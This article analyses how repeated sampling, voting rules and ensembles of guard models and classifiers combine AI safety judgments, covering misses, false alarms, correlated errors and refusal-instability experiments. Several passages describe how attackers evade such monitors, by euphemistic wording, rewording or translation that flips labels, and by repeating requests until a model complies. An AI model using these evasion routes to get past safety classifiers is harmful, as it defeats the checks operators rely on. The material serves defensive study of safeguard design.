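# Repeated sampling, voting and model ensembles for AI safety judgments

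## Safety judgments and the ways to combine them

Repeated sampling, voting and model ensembles are ways to combine several decisions into one. Engineers apply them to AI safety because chatbots and moderation systems repeatedly decide whether to answer a request or whether a text is harmful. Each of these decisions is a safety judgment. The simplest system makes each judgment once, with one model. That judgment can be wrong by chance, because of how a sentence is worded, or because the model has learned something false about what is harmful. Combining judgments reduces only some of these errors.

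### Refusals and classifications

A chat model makes a safety judgment whenever it declines a request or goes ahead with it. Developers train this behaviour into the model. The judgment appears only in the wording of the reply, so a person or a program has to read the reply to identify it.

A guard model is a separate model that gives an explicit verdict by labeling text against a written safety policy. An early example is Meta's Llama Guard (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023). Its input has four parts: a list of numbered harm categories with descriptions, an instruction to assess either the user or the assistant, the conversation itself, and the required output format. The model then writes "safe" or "unsafe" on one line and, if the answer is "unsafe", the violated categories on the next. Inan and colleagues treat classifying prompts and classifying replies as separate tasks because a harmless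 question can get a harmful reply. In one of their sample conversations, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the assistant recommends stealing one from the zoo.

A classifier can detect some harm only by reading the prompt and reply together. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe attackers who got a model to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", which looks innocent in the reply alone. To catch such attacks, they developed an exchange classifier at Anthropic that first assesses the prompt, then keeps assessing the reply alongside the prompt as the chat model writes it.

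Guard models can use more than two labels. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) adds a third, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or on whose policy applies. For replies, Qwen3Guard also outputs a separate line on whether the assistant refused. Harm and refusal are separate questions because an assistant can answer a dangerous request with generalities that neither refuse nor help.

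In research and testing, a general-purpose language model often does the labelling. This judge grades another model's output using a rubric in its prompt.

### Misses, false alarms and thresholds

A safety judgment can be wrong in two ways. A miss, or false negative, occurs when a classifier labels harmful content harmless or a chat model answers a harmful request. A false alarm, or false positive, occurs when the system flags or refuses something harmless.

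Most classifiers produce a score before they produce a label. In Llama Guard, the score is the probability that the model's first output token (a word or piece of a word) is "unsafe" rather than "safe". The operator picks a threshold and blocks whatever scores above it. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. Qwen3Guard's "strict" and "loose" modes are in effect two thresholds, since strict mode treats controversial content as unsafe and loose mode treats it as safe.

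Operators often fix the false-alarm rate first and accept the misses that result. Cunningham and colleagues, for instance, set some of their classifiers to flag 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges. At that rate, a service that handles ten million harmless exchanges a day would wrongly refuse ten thousand of them. Any comparison between a single classifier and a combination of several has to take false alarms into account. If a combination catches more harm but also flags more of everything else, lowering the threshold on one classifier may achieve the same result for less money.

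The attack success rate measures misses under deliberate attack, as the share of adversarial attempts that obtain harmful output. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, warn that the term covers several different quantities. Success may be judged by a human reader, a language model, or a simple program that searches the reply for set phrases, and the three will not always agree. The number of tries also matters. A one-shot rate counts each attempt once, while other studies let the attacker draw many replies to the same prompt and keep the most harmful. If each draw has an independent 10% chance of success, an attacker with ten draws succeeds about 65% of the time against an unchanged model.

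### Why one input gets different verdicts

The software that runs a language model deliberately adds randomness to its output. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random using those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how likely the software is to pick less probable tokens, and a random seed determines the sequence of draws. Each token affects the ones after it, so a different early draw can lead the model to answer a request that it refused in another run.

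At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, a procedure known as greedy decoding. Even then, the same input often gives different outputs. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch, which varies with traffic, determines the order in which the processor adds up its partial sums. A verdict can therefore depend very slightly on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

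These rounding differences are small, and they change the chosen token only when two candidates are nearly tied. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026), the token flips when the numerical disturbance is large enough to reverse the gap between the scores of the two leading tokens. A guard model that answers in one word is therefore at risk on borderline items, where "safe" and "unsafe" have almost the same score. The paper adds that the disturbance comes from a small set of possible arithmetic paths, and the same path always gives the same result, so it is not random in the ordinary sense. Repeating a query at temperature zero is thus a poor way to collect votes, because most of the votes will be copies of one another.

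Number formats and hardware can also change a model's output. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) obtained different greedy outputs from one model on one machine by switching between two 16-bit number formats. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports the same effect from changing the type and number of processors.

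Rewording an input can also change a guard model's judgment, even when the meaning stays the same. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) give the example of a guard model that scored the polite refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" at 0.98 for safety and another, "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations", at 0.41. They call this a label flip, because the scores fall on opposite sides of a 0.5 threshold. How much wording matters seems to depend on the guard and on which text changes. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) reworded the user's request but not the action the guard had to judge, and used trivial spacing changes as a placebo. For general-purpose models, English rewording had little more effect than the placebo. Translation into other languages had a larger effect.

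### Three sources of votes

The cheapest way to get several judgments is to sample the same model repeatedly on the same input. Wang, Wei and colleagues at Google introduced this method, which they called self-consistency, in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). They used it for arithmetic and commonsense problems, not for safety. The model reasoned in writing before answering, and they sampled many such responses to each problem, discarded the reasoning, and took the most common final answer. They expected correct chains of reasoning to agree more than incorrect ones, because different mistakes tend to lead to different answers. Wang and colleagues describe the result as a "self-ensemble" of one model.

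The rationale for majority voting applies only partly to safety judgments. Wrong answers to an arithmetic problem are spread over many numbers, so the right answer can win with 40% of the samples. With a yes-or-no label, every error is the same wrong answer, so a model that is right on 40% of its samples loses the vote. Repeated sampling can correct occasional errors, but when the model is wrong on most of its samples, drawing more of them makes the wrong verdict more consistent.

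Agreement among samples does not measure accuracy. *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs* (Nowak, 2025) defines the self-consistency error on an input as the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability of a positive answer. This is how often the model departs from its own most probable label, whether or not that label is correct. A guard model that labels a harmful message harmless on 95 samples out of 100 has a self-consistency error of only 0.05 on that message, even though it is wrong nearly every time.

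Votes can also come from altered copies of the input. In perturb-and-vote, the system makes several randomly altered copies of the text, by swapping characters or rephrasing, then judges each copy and counts the verdicts. Nowak's note lists the rephrasing variant as prompt ensembling. This can cancel errors that depend on the exact form of the text, such as the label flips that Pinneri and Louizos describe, or an attack that works only if a particular string of characters is intact. Errors about the content remain, because every faithful copy has the same content. A heavy enough change also destroys the meaning that the model is supposed to judge.

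Using different models is the most expensive source of varied judgments and the only one that could correct a fixed mistake in a single model. A guard model that was never trained on a certain kind of threat will miss it in every sample and every paraphrase, but a model with other training data may catch it. The benefit depends on how often the models fail on the same items (their error correlation). Models trained on similar text under similar policies may well share mistakes, and if a policy draws the line in the wrong place, every model that follows it will misjudge the same items.

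A system can mix these sources. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) presents a detector that runs several models on several altered samples of one text, which gives a prediction for each pair of model and sample.

### Counting the votes

Short labels are easier to count than free-text replies. Wang and colleagues noted that self-consistency needs either a fixed set of possible answers or a way to tell whether two open-ended texts agree. For refusals, researchers usually have a judge label each reply first. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, uses the labels "refuse", "partial" and "comply". The judge in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) chooses among "complied", "refused" and "deflected", where "deflected" means that the reply engages with the request but offers nothing a person could act on.

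The extra step introduces its own errors. Anyone who wants a two-way vote must also decide how to count the middle label. If five replies to one request consist of two refusals, one partial answer and two full answers, the majority depends on whether the partial answer counts as a refusal or an answer.

The system needs a rule for combining the voters' labels. If five voters give a message harm scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20, and each voter flags anything above 0.5, two of the five flag the message.

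| Rule | Calculation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Any-flag | one flag needed, two raised | block |
| Majority | three flags needed, two raised | allow |
| Unanimity | five flags needed, two raised | allow |
| Averaged scores | 2.75 ÷ 5 = 0.55, above 0.5 | block |
| Weighted scores, last three voters counting double | 3.65 ÷ 8 = 0.46, below 0.5 | allow |

The rows use the same five voters and differ only in the rule. Any-flag and unanimity are the extremes, and medical statisticians have studied both for combining diagnostic tests. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* calls them "believe the positive" and "believe the negative". More voters can only add flags under any-flag, so misses fall and false alarms rise, while under unanimity they can only remove flags, which has the opposite effect. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* describes the same trade-off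 for any number of tests. Majority voting lies between the two extremes, and an operator can also require two or four flags out of five.

An even number of voters can tie on a yes-or-no label, so the rule for breaking ties is part of the safety policy. *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026) describes an ensemble that classifies harmful German social media posts and resolves ties in favour of the most common class. A more cautious operator might block a post when the vote is tied.

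Averaging takes into account how confident each voter is, which counting votes ignores. In the example, two voters are nearly certain of harm and three are mildly doubtful, and the two raise the average above the threshold. Averaging makes sense only if a score of 0.9 means roughly the same thing from every voter, which is a fair assumption for five samples of one model but a weaker one for five different models. Weighting the voters is one way to address this difference. The weights can reflect how accurate each voter has been on examples with known labels, or they can vary from case to case, as in the content detector described above, where a small neural network assigns a weight to every prediction in the grid.

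### Voting and cascades

Under all of these rules, every voter judges every input. A cascade avoids most of that work by screening everything with a classifier that needs little compute and passing only suspicious items to one that needs more. In Cunningham and colleagues' version, an input flagged at the first stage gets a second check rather than a refusal, so the first classifier's threshold can be low even though this causes many false alarms.

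Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, compare two medical tests given side by side with the same two given in sequence. If the rule requires two positives, a negative first test makes the second unnecessary, so both procedures give the same verdicts. A cascade that blocks only when both stages flag is therefore a unanimity vote of two that skips the second vote when it could not change the result.

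The formula of Böttcher and colleagues shows how many judgments a cascade saves. Suppose 1% of messages are harmful, and the first classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 messages it passes on about 59, so the system makes 1,059 judgments where a full vote would make 2,000. The cascade has the same weakness as a unanimity rule, because a harmful message that the first classifier misses never reaches the better one. A variant from medical testing, "believe the extreme", uses the more expensive second test only when the first gives an indeterminate result, and then treats a positive on either test as decisive. It does not correct confident mistakes by the first test.

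## What the mathematics of voting predicts

### The jury theorem

The usual case for majority voting rests on a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a group that chooses by majority vote between two options, one of them correct. Each voter must have the same probability *p* of being right, and *p* must be above one half. The voters must also be independent, so that one voter's mistake on a case gives no information about whether the others are mistaken. Under these conditions, a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one (counting only odd numbers of voters, to avoid ties), and this probability approaches 1 as the group grows.

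Suppose five independent voters are each right 90% of the time. The majority is right if at least three of them are. Exactly three are right 7.3% of the time, four 32.8% and all five 59.0%, for a total of 99.1%, so voting cuts the error rate from 10% to 0.9%. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) gives an upper limit on the majority's error rate for *k* independent voters who are each right with probability *p* > ½. The limit is exp(−2*k*(*p* − ½)²), which shrinks exponentially as *k* grows. With 25 voters at 90%, it is below 0.04%. When voters are usually wrong, voting makes the result worse. If each of five voters is right 30% of the time, the majority is right only 16% of the time.

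The requirement of equal accuracy matters too. A voter who is right 95% of the time does better alone than in a majority vote with two independent voters who are each right 70% of the time. The two weaker voters can outvote the better one, so the majority is right 88.9% of the time.

Independence is hard to achieve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* points out that voters who never communicate can still make the same mistakes because they share evidence, concepts and methods. If a witness lies convincingly, most of the jurors who heard the testimony will be wrong, even if they vote in secret. Similarly, a misleading text can lead most guard models to the same wrong verdict, even if they have no access to each other's verdicts.

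Looking at one type of case at a time can restore independence. Among trials with a convincing liar, for example, the jurors' remaining differences may well be independent. But most jurors are wrong in those trials, so the condition on accuracy fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a fundamental tension between the two conditions and gives a version of the theorem that allows for it. As the group grows, its accuracy approaches the share of cases in which each voter is more likely right than wrong, plus half the share in which the odds are even. That limit is below 100% whenever some cases mislead the voters.

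An analysis of voting on safety judgments should first separate harmful items from harmless ones. Suppose one message in 1,000 is harmful. A guard model that labels everything harmless is right 99.9% of the time, but a panel of a hundred such models would miss every harmful message. Voting reduces misses only if the voters are right more than half the time on the harmful items alone.

### Repeated samples from one model

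When one model judges the same item several times, each sample uses fresh random draws, so for that item the samples are independent and equally likely to be right. The jury theorem therefore applies to each item separately. With more votes, the verdict converges on the model's most common answer for that item, even if that answer is wrong.

The effect of voting on a whole test set depends on the mix of items. Suppose a model's samples are right with probability 0.95 on the easy 80% of items and with probability 0.30 on the other 20%. A single sample is then right 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 82.0% of the time. The last column below gives the prediction based only on that average, assuming independent voters.

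| Votes | Right on easy items | Right on hard items | Right overall | Independent voters at 82% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 30.0% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 21.6% | 83.7% | 91.4% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 16.3% | 83.2% | 95.6% |
| 9 | over 99.9% | 9.9% | 82.0% | 98.8% |
| 25 | over 99.9% | 1.7% | 80.3% | over 99.9% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 80.0% | 100% |

Five votes gain 1.2 percentage points, compared with 13.6 if the votes were independent. Nine votes do no better than one, and an unlimited number does worse, because a single sample catches some hard items by chance and a majority vote overrules those catches. If the hard items are all one kind of threat, a guard model that catches 30% of them with a single sample will catch almost none as the number of votes grows.

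The overall figures follow a formula derived in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) for items of two difficulty levels. It averages the majority's accuracy on easy and hard items, weighted by how common each type is. The formula also explains why accuracy first rises and then falls. Two extra votes can change the outcome only when the majority leads by a single vote. On items where each vote has a 0.95 probability of being correct, such close results almost disappear after a few samples, so accuracy soon stops rising. At 0.30 they stay common for longer, and accuracy keeps falling as extra votes overturn majorities that were right by chance.

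Chen and colleagues also give the number of votes that maximises accuracy in such a case. With a share *a* of easy items, and probabilities *p*₁ on easy items and *p*₂ on hard ones, it is

2 × ln[*a*(2*p*₁ − 1) / ((1 − *a*)(1 − 2*p*₂))] ÷ ln[*p*₂(1 − *p*₂) / (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))].

For the example, this comes to 2 × ln 9 ÷ ln 4.42, or about 2.96, so three votes are best. Accuracy can also fall at first and then recover as votes are added, if a single vote is only slightly more likely than not to be right on the easy items and very unlikely to be right on the hard ones. This happened in one of their simulations, where those probabilities were 0.65 and 0.10.

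They also tested this on real data by having GPT-3.5, now an old model, check 500 factual claims, each with four possible verdicts. As the number of calls increased from 2 to 1,000, accuracy again rose and then fell. On one claim, the model gave the correct verdict 34% of the time and a particular wrong one 56% of the time, so with enough votes, the wrong verdict was certain to win. A newer model would favor a wrong verdict on fewer claims, but adding votes would still lead to the wrong answer on those.

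Fortuna and Bertalanič tested the underlying assumption, that samples for a given question are independent of each other, on 13 open-weight models with up to 30 samples per question. The questions covered mathematics, science and general knowledge, and the prompts asked for the answer before any explanation. The assumption predicted the accuracy of voting to within half a percentage point on average. Voting added almost nothing to accuracy, although the chance that at least one sample was right rose by 5 to 20 percentage points. The correct answer was often among the samples but was not the most common one.

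### The effective number of votes

Shared difficulty makes the errors of repeated samples correlated across items, even though no sample influences another. The effective number of votes measures how much information this correlation removes. Suppose *k* voters have errors with the same variance *v*, and every pair has the same error correlation *r*. The variance of their sum contains *v* once for each voter and *rv* once for each of the *k*(*k* − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by *k*² gives the variance of their average:

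*v*(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*.

An average of *n* independent voters has variance *v*/*n*. Setting the two equal and solving for *n* gives the effective number of votes:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

If their votes are uncorrelated, *k* voters are worth *k* independent ones, and if their votes are perfectly correlated, they are worth only one. As *k* grows, the number of independent voters they are worth approaches 1/*r* but never exceeds it, where *r* is the correlation. At *r* = 0.5 the limit is 2, with five voters worth 1.7 independent ones and a hundred worth 1.98. At *r* = 0.1 the limit is 10. Statisticians developed the formula for surveys in which people from the same household or town give similar answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies it to panels of language-model judges.

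For repeated samples of one model, *r* depends only on how much the items vary in difficulty. Fortuna and Bertalanič give it as the variance of the per-item probability of being right, divided by *m*(1 − *m*), where *m* is the average probability. In the example above this is 0.0676 ÷ 0.1476, or 0.46. Five samples are therefore equivalent to 1.8 independent votes, and unlimited samples are equivalent to 2.2.

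The effective number of votes describes the precision of an average, not how often a majority is right. Another model might always be right on 67.6% of items and be right with probability 0.444 on the rest. Its average accuracy would again be 82% and the correlation between its samples would again be 0.46, so its effective number of votes would be the same as before. But unlimited voting would lower its accuracy to 67.6%, compared with 80% for the first model. To know whether voting will help, an operator has to estimate how many items the model gets right less than half the time, which takes several samples per item on a labelled test set.

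Majority voting is only one way to combine verdicts, so a better rule might be expected to recover the lost information. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, prove that for a common form of correlation no rule can do so completely. In their model, each voter has a hidden score on each item, made up of a part common to all voters and a part of its own, and the voter errs when the score falls below a cutoff. The two labels are equally common. As the number of voters grows without limit, the error of the best possible rule approaches

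Φ(Φ⁻¹(*e*) / √*c*),

where *e* is the error rate of one voter, *c* is the correlation between the hidden scores, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For voters with a 10% error rate and *c* = 0.5, the floor is 3.5%. At *c* = 0.8 it is 7.6%, so an unlimited panel removes less than a quarter of one voter's errors. The reason is that when the common part of the score is low enough, more than half of all voters err, and their verdicts look exactly like those of a panel that is right about an item with the opposite label.

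Correlated errors also change which models to choose as voters. Turkmen and colleagues show that if errors are independent, the best panel of a given size consists of the most accurate models available. This no longer holds when errors are correlated, because a less accurate model may add more new information than a more accurate one.

### When two detectors miss the same input

Many safety systems use only two or three detectors, and for them it is easier to work directly with joint misses. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of harmful inputs that each of two detectors misses. Under an any-flag rule, harm gets through only when both miss it. Independent detectors would both miss a share *p*₁*p*₂. The correlation *r* between their misses is, by definition, the excess of joint misses over that product, divided by √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)). Rearranging gives the joint miss rate:

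*p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) applies this identity to safeguards stacked around a language model. If two detectors each miss 10% of harmful inputs and their misses are independent, they jointly miss 1%. If *r* is 0.5, they jointly miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%. The second detector then catches 45% of the harmful inputs that the first misses, compared with 90% if their misses were independent. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that correlation reduces the benefit of a second detector but doesn't remove it, and that going from 10% to 5.5% may still be worthwhile.

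A given value of *r* can be misleading when the detectors differ in quality. Suppose one misses 10% of harmful inputs and the other 1%. They can jointly miss at most 1%, and *r* is then only 0.30. This moderate-sounding correlation would mean that the weaker detector misses every harmful input the better one misses, so adding it would not catch any more. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore caution against comparing *r* across pairs with different miss rates. The joint miss rate is easier to interpret.

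The identity also shows that two detectors can do better together than independent ones if their misses are negatively correlated. If the two detectors with 10% miss rates had a correlation of −0.11, they would never miss the same input. Building one detector specifically to catch what the other misses could move the correlation towards that value.

These predictions assume that both detectors judge the same input. In a deployed system, one safeguard may change the text before the next one reads it, and an attacker who can try repeatedly will search for inputs that get past both. A developer who measures the correlation on a fixed test set will miss both effects.

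### Voting rules and false alarms

The same calculations apply to false alarms. Suppose each of five independent detectors catches 90% of harmful inputs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The number of flags required to block an input then determines how often the system misses harmful inputs and how often it blocks harmless ones.

| Flags needed out of five | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
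| One (any-flag) | 0.001% | 4.9% |
| Two | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| Three (majority) | 0.9% | 0.001% |
| Five (unanimity) | 41% | almost none |
| A single detector, for comparison | 10% | 1% |

Any-flag nearly eliminates misses, but it multiplies false alarms by almost five. To bring false alarms back to 1%, the operator would have to set each detector to flag only about 0.2% of harmless inputs, and each would then catch less than 90% of the harmful ones. Requiring two or three flags produces fewer misses and fewer false alarms than the single detector, which changing that detector's threshold could not do.

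That double improvement depends on independence. If the five detectors always gave the same verdict, every row would show 10% misses and 1% false alarms. If their verdicts are partly correlated, the result falls somewhere in between. Correlation can also help, because correlated false alarms overlap. Two detectors with 1% false alarms each produce 2.0% under any-flag if they are independent, and 1.5% if the correlation is 0.5. The correlation on harmless inputs can also differ from the correlation on harmful ones. Two detectors that both react to the word "bomb" might share most of their false alarms but few of their misses, so an evaluation has to measure the two correlations separately.

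### When harm is rare

Most traffic to a chatbot is harmless, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than correct flags. Suppose 100 of 100,000 messages are harmful. A detector that catches 90% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones makes 90 correct flags and 999 false alarms, so only about 8% of its flags are right. An any-flag rule with five such detectors, if they were independent, would catch practically all 100 harmful messages, but it would also flag about 4,900 harmless ones, and only about 2% of its flags would be right.

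Requiring detectors to agree solves this problem much less well when their errors are correlated. If two independent detectors must both flag a message, they correctly block 81 harmful messages and wrongly block about 10 harmless ones, so 89% of the blocks are right. If their verdicts have a correlation of 0.5 on both harmful and harmless messages, they correctly block about 86 and wrongly block about 504, so only 14% of the blocks are right. The correlation barely changes detection, but it multiplies the wrong blocks by about fifty. When harm is rare, an operator who relies on agreement to protect ordinary users needs to know whether the detectors raise false alarms on the same harmless messages.

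### A majority that withstands changes to the input

The results so far concern how often a vote is right on average. Someone trying to evade a classifier, however, looks for a small change that will reverse its verdict on one particular text. Maloyan (2026) proves a simple theorem about that situation in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*.

A model is robust on an input if it gives the same label to every text within some fixed distance of that input, such as every version with up to three changed characters. For an odd number of models, the theorem states that if a strict majority are robust on an input and agree on its label, the majority vote returns that label for every text within that distance. The proof takes one step, since those models form a majority and all keep the same label on every such text. With five models, three robust ones that agree are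 enough, even if an attacker can make the other two output anything.

The robust models must agree. If two of them label a message harmful and one labels it harmless, the other two models decide the outcome, and an attacker who can flip them controls the vote.

Unlike Condorcet's theorem, this one does not need independence, but it guarantees less because a robust label can be wrong. For example, three models satisfy the theorem if they all mistake a threat for a joke and continue to do so however anyone misspells it. Maloyan therefore separates this theorem, which is about the stability of a verdict under small changes, from Condorcet's, which is about its accuracy. The guarantee covers only changes within the chosen distance, so it does not cover an attacker who rewrites the whole request. Using several copies of one model with fixed outputs does not strengthen the guarantee, since either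 all of them are robust on an input or none is.

### Evidence from redundant software

Engineers faced the question of shared errors in the 1970s and 1980s, when some proposed making critical software reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program and taking a vote among their outputs. This method is called N-version programming. The Airbus A310 controlled its slats and flaps with two such programs and disconnected the system if they disagreed. The expected benefit of N-version programming depended on the versions failing independently.

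Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested that assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether an object was a threat and whether to launch an interceptor. After every program had passed 200 test cases, the researchers ran all 27 on a million randomly generated cases and compared the results with those of a program that had already passed several million tests.

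Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases, and six of those never failed. But the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some cases eight failed at once. Even if every program had failed on 1% of the cases, which is worse than any of them did, the chance of eight independent failures coinciding on at least one of the million cases would be only about 1 in 5,000.

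Knight and Leveson had suspected that people who solve a hard problem separately tend to make the same mistakes, for instance at boundary conditions. When they asked the students which parts had been most difficult, the answers were surprisingly similar. The mixed-difficulty problem therefore affects programmers as well as samples. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and the researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accusing some critics of misdescribing their work.

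Testing cannot easily establish independence either. Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical systems need, because joint failures are too rare to observe. Testing is difficult even at much lower reliability. To be 95% confident that two guard models jointly miss fewer than 1 in 10,000 harmful inputs, a team would need about 30,000 harmful test inputs without a single joint miss, and those inputs would have to resemble the ones that users and attackers will send.

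*Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) applies these lessons to computer security. If two versions each fail once in 1,000 uses, an engineer who assumes independence would claim that both fail together once in a million uses. Littlewood and Strigini call such claims "hard to justify and rarely (if ever) correct". By the joint-miss identity, a correlation of only 0.1 raises the joint failure rate to about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the independent figure. They add that diverse versions in experiments were still much more reliable on average than single ones. The dependence between versions should therefore be measured, because the gain depends on it as well as on the quality of each version.

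Littlewood and Strigini also note that keeping development teams apart reduces correlation between failures by removing some common causes. But models of the process show that any remaining common influence, even receiving the same inputs, leads to positive correlation. Requiring the teams to use different methods can reduce correlation further, and in theory could even produce versions that never fail together. For layered security, Littlewood and Strigini recommend making each layer especially strong against the threats most likely to get through the others. A detector that is worse by itself can therefore be the better second layer. Suppose the first detector misses 10% of harmful inputs. Adding a second that also misses 10% leaves 5.5% uncaught if the correlation between their misses is 0.5, while adding one that misses 20% leaves 3.2% if the correlation is 0.1.

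## Experiments that sample one model repeatedly

Repeated sampling can change the outcome only on items where a model's verdict varies from run to run. An experiment can count those items or test whether voting brings the verdicts closer to human labels. For refusals and harm labels, researchers have mostly counted the items that vary.

### Refusals that change between runs

In the October 2026 revision of *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen tested four open-weight chat models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The prompts were 876 harmful requests from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, with no jailbreak text added. Each model answered every request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures, which gave 70,080 replies. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance.

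Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label over the 20 runs, though one label still dominated in most of these cases. Larsen's stability index is the share of runs that gave the most common label, and only 7% to 12% of requests scored below 0.8.

| Model | Label changed in 20 runs | Index below 0.8 | Label changed across 5 seeds, temperature 0 | Label changed across 5 seeds, temperature 1 |
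|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 6.7% | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 10.4% | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.0% | 18.4% |

Higher temperatures made the labels less stable. Averaged over the four models, the share of requests whose label changed between seeds rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1. The average index fell only from 0.977 to 0.942, because most requests get the same label at any temperature. The models were least consistent at temperature 1 but also safest, since they complied least often there. Larsen suggests that replies at that temperature may be less coherent and so fail to engage with the request.

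Much of the instability came from requests about copyright. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and found 112 such requests. About 89% of these had an index below 0.8, compared with 22% of the hacking requests and none of the 15 self-harm requests. The models fully complied with copyright requests 46% of the time. They seem to apply no consistent standard for whether reproducing a copyrighted passage is harmful at all. Voting could make their answers to such requests more consistent, but the developer would still have to decide which answer is right.

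The middle label, for partial answers, also accounts for many of the flips. With three labels, the average flip rate was 24.9%. It fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial answers as compliance, and to 11.4% when he counted them as refusals. A change in scoring can therefore remove more than half of the measured instability, though about one request in nine still gets both labels.

Some of the remaining changes come from the judge, not the model. Larsen looked at requests where all five replies at temperature 0 were identical, character for character. The judge gave mixed labels on one of 643 such requests for Llama 3.1 8B and on nine of 154 for Qwen 2.5 7B. At least nine of Qwen's 81 label changes at temperature 0 are therefore measurement errors. The real number may be higher, since the check covers only identical replies. The judge ran at its default temperature of 1, which probably contributed.

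A second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, labelled the replies of two of the models and agreed with Claude on 89.1% of them. It labelled 940 replies as refusals that Claude had labelled as full compliance. When Larsen kept only the replies on which both judges agreed, the flip rate for these two models fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. That filter may also have removed some replies that really were borderline, so the drop can't be attributed to the judges' errors alone.

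### How many samples a stable verdict needs

For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen also calculated how often the most common label in a smaller number of runs matched the most common label in all 20. This analysis used the Llama judge's labels.

| Runs drawn | Agreement with the 20-run majority |
|---|---|
| 1 | 92.5% |
| 3 | 95.1% |
| 5 | 96.3% |
| 10 | 97.8% |

These figures combine all four temperatures. At temperature 0, a single run matched the majority of the five seeds 98.7% of the time. At temperature 1, a single run matched it 90.3% of the time, and three runs matched it 94.8% of the time. Larsen therefore recommends one run per prompt for evaluations at temperature 0 and more runs at higher temperatures.

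The percentages somewhat overstate how often a smaller sample would agree with the majority from a separate set of 20 runs. Larsen drew the smaller samples from the same 20 runs that defined the majority, so a sample of ten included half the runs it was compared against.

A more important limit is that the study uses the model's own majority as the reference, so it measures stability rather than correctness. In one of Larsen's examples, a request for harmful instructions received 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 full answers. If partial answers count as compliance, the vote is 17 to 3 in favour of complying. A single run refuses this request 15% of the time, while a majority vote over five runs would refuse it less than 3% of the time.

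The same problem limits voting as a defence against people who repeat a request. In 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request, the model fully complied at least once. For half of those 454 combinations, Larsen estimated that an attacker would need two tries or fewer on average. That average is one divided by the compliance rate, so the model must have complied in at least half of its runs. A majority vote could block repeated attempts where compliance is rare, but not in these cases.

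### Repeated runs of guard models

Few published tests run a guard model repeatedly on harm labeling. Those that do mostly report how much the overall score varies, which is little help in predicting how well a vote would do.

The broadest example is *BELLS-O*, a benchmark of moderation systems by Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026). They evaluated guard models and general-purpose models on 1,400 prompts, of which 300 were harmless and the rest covered 11 categories of harm. They ran the moderation tests five times, mostly at temperature 0. Across 45 configurations, the standard deviation of accuracy between runs was at most 0.0074.

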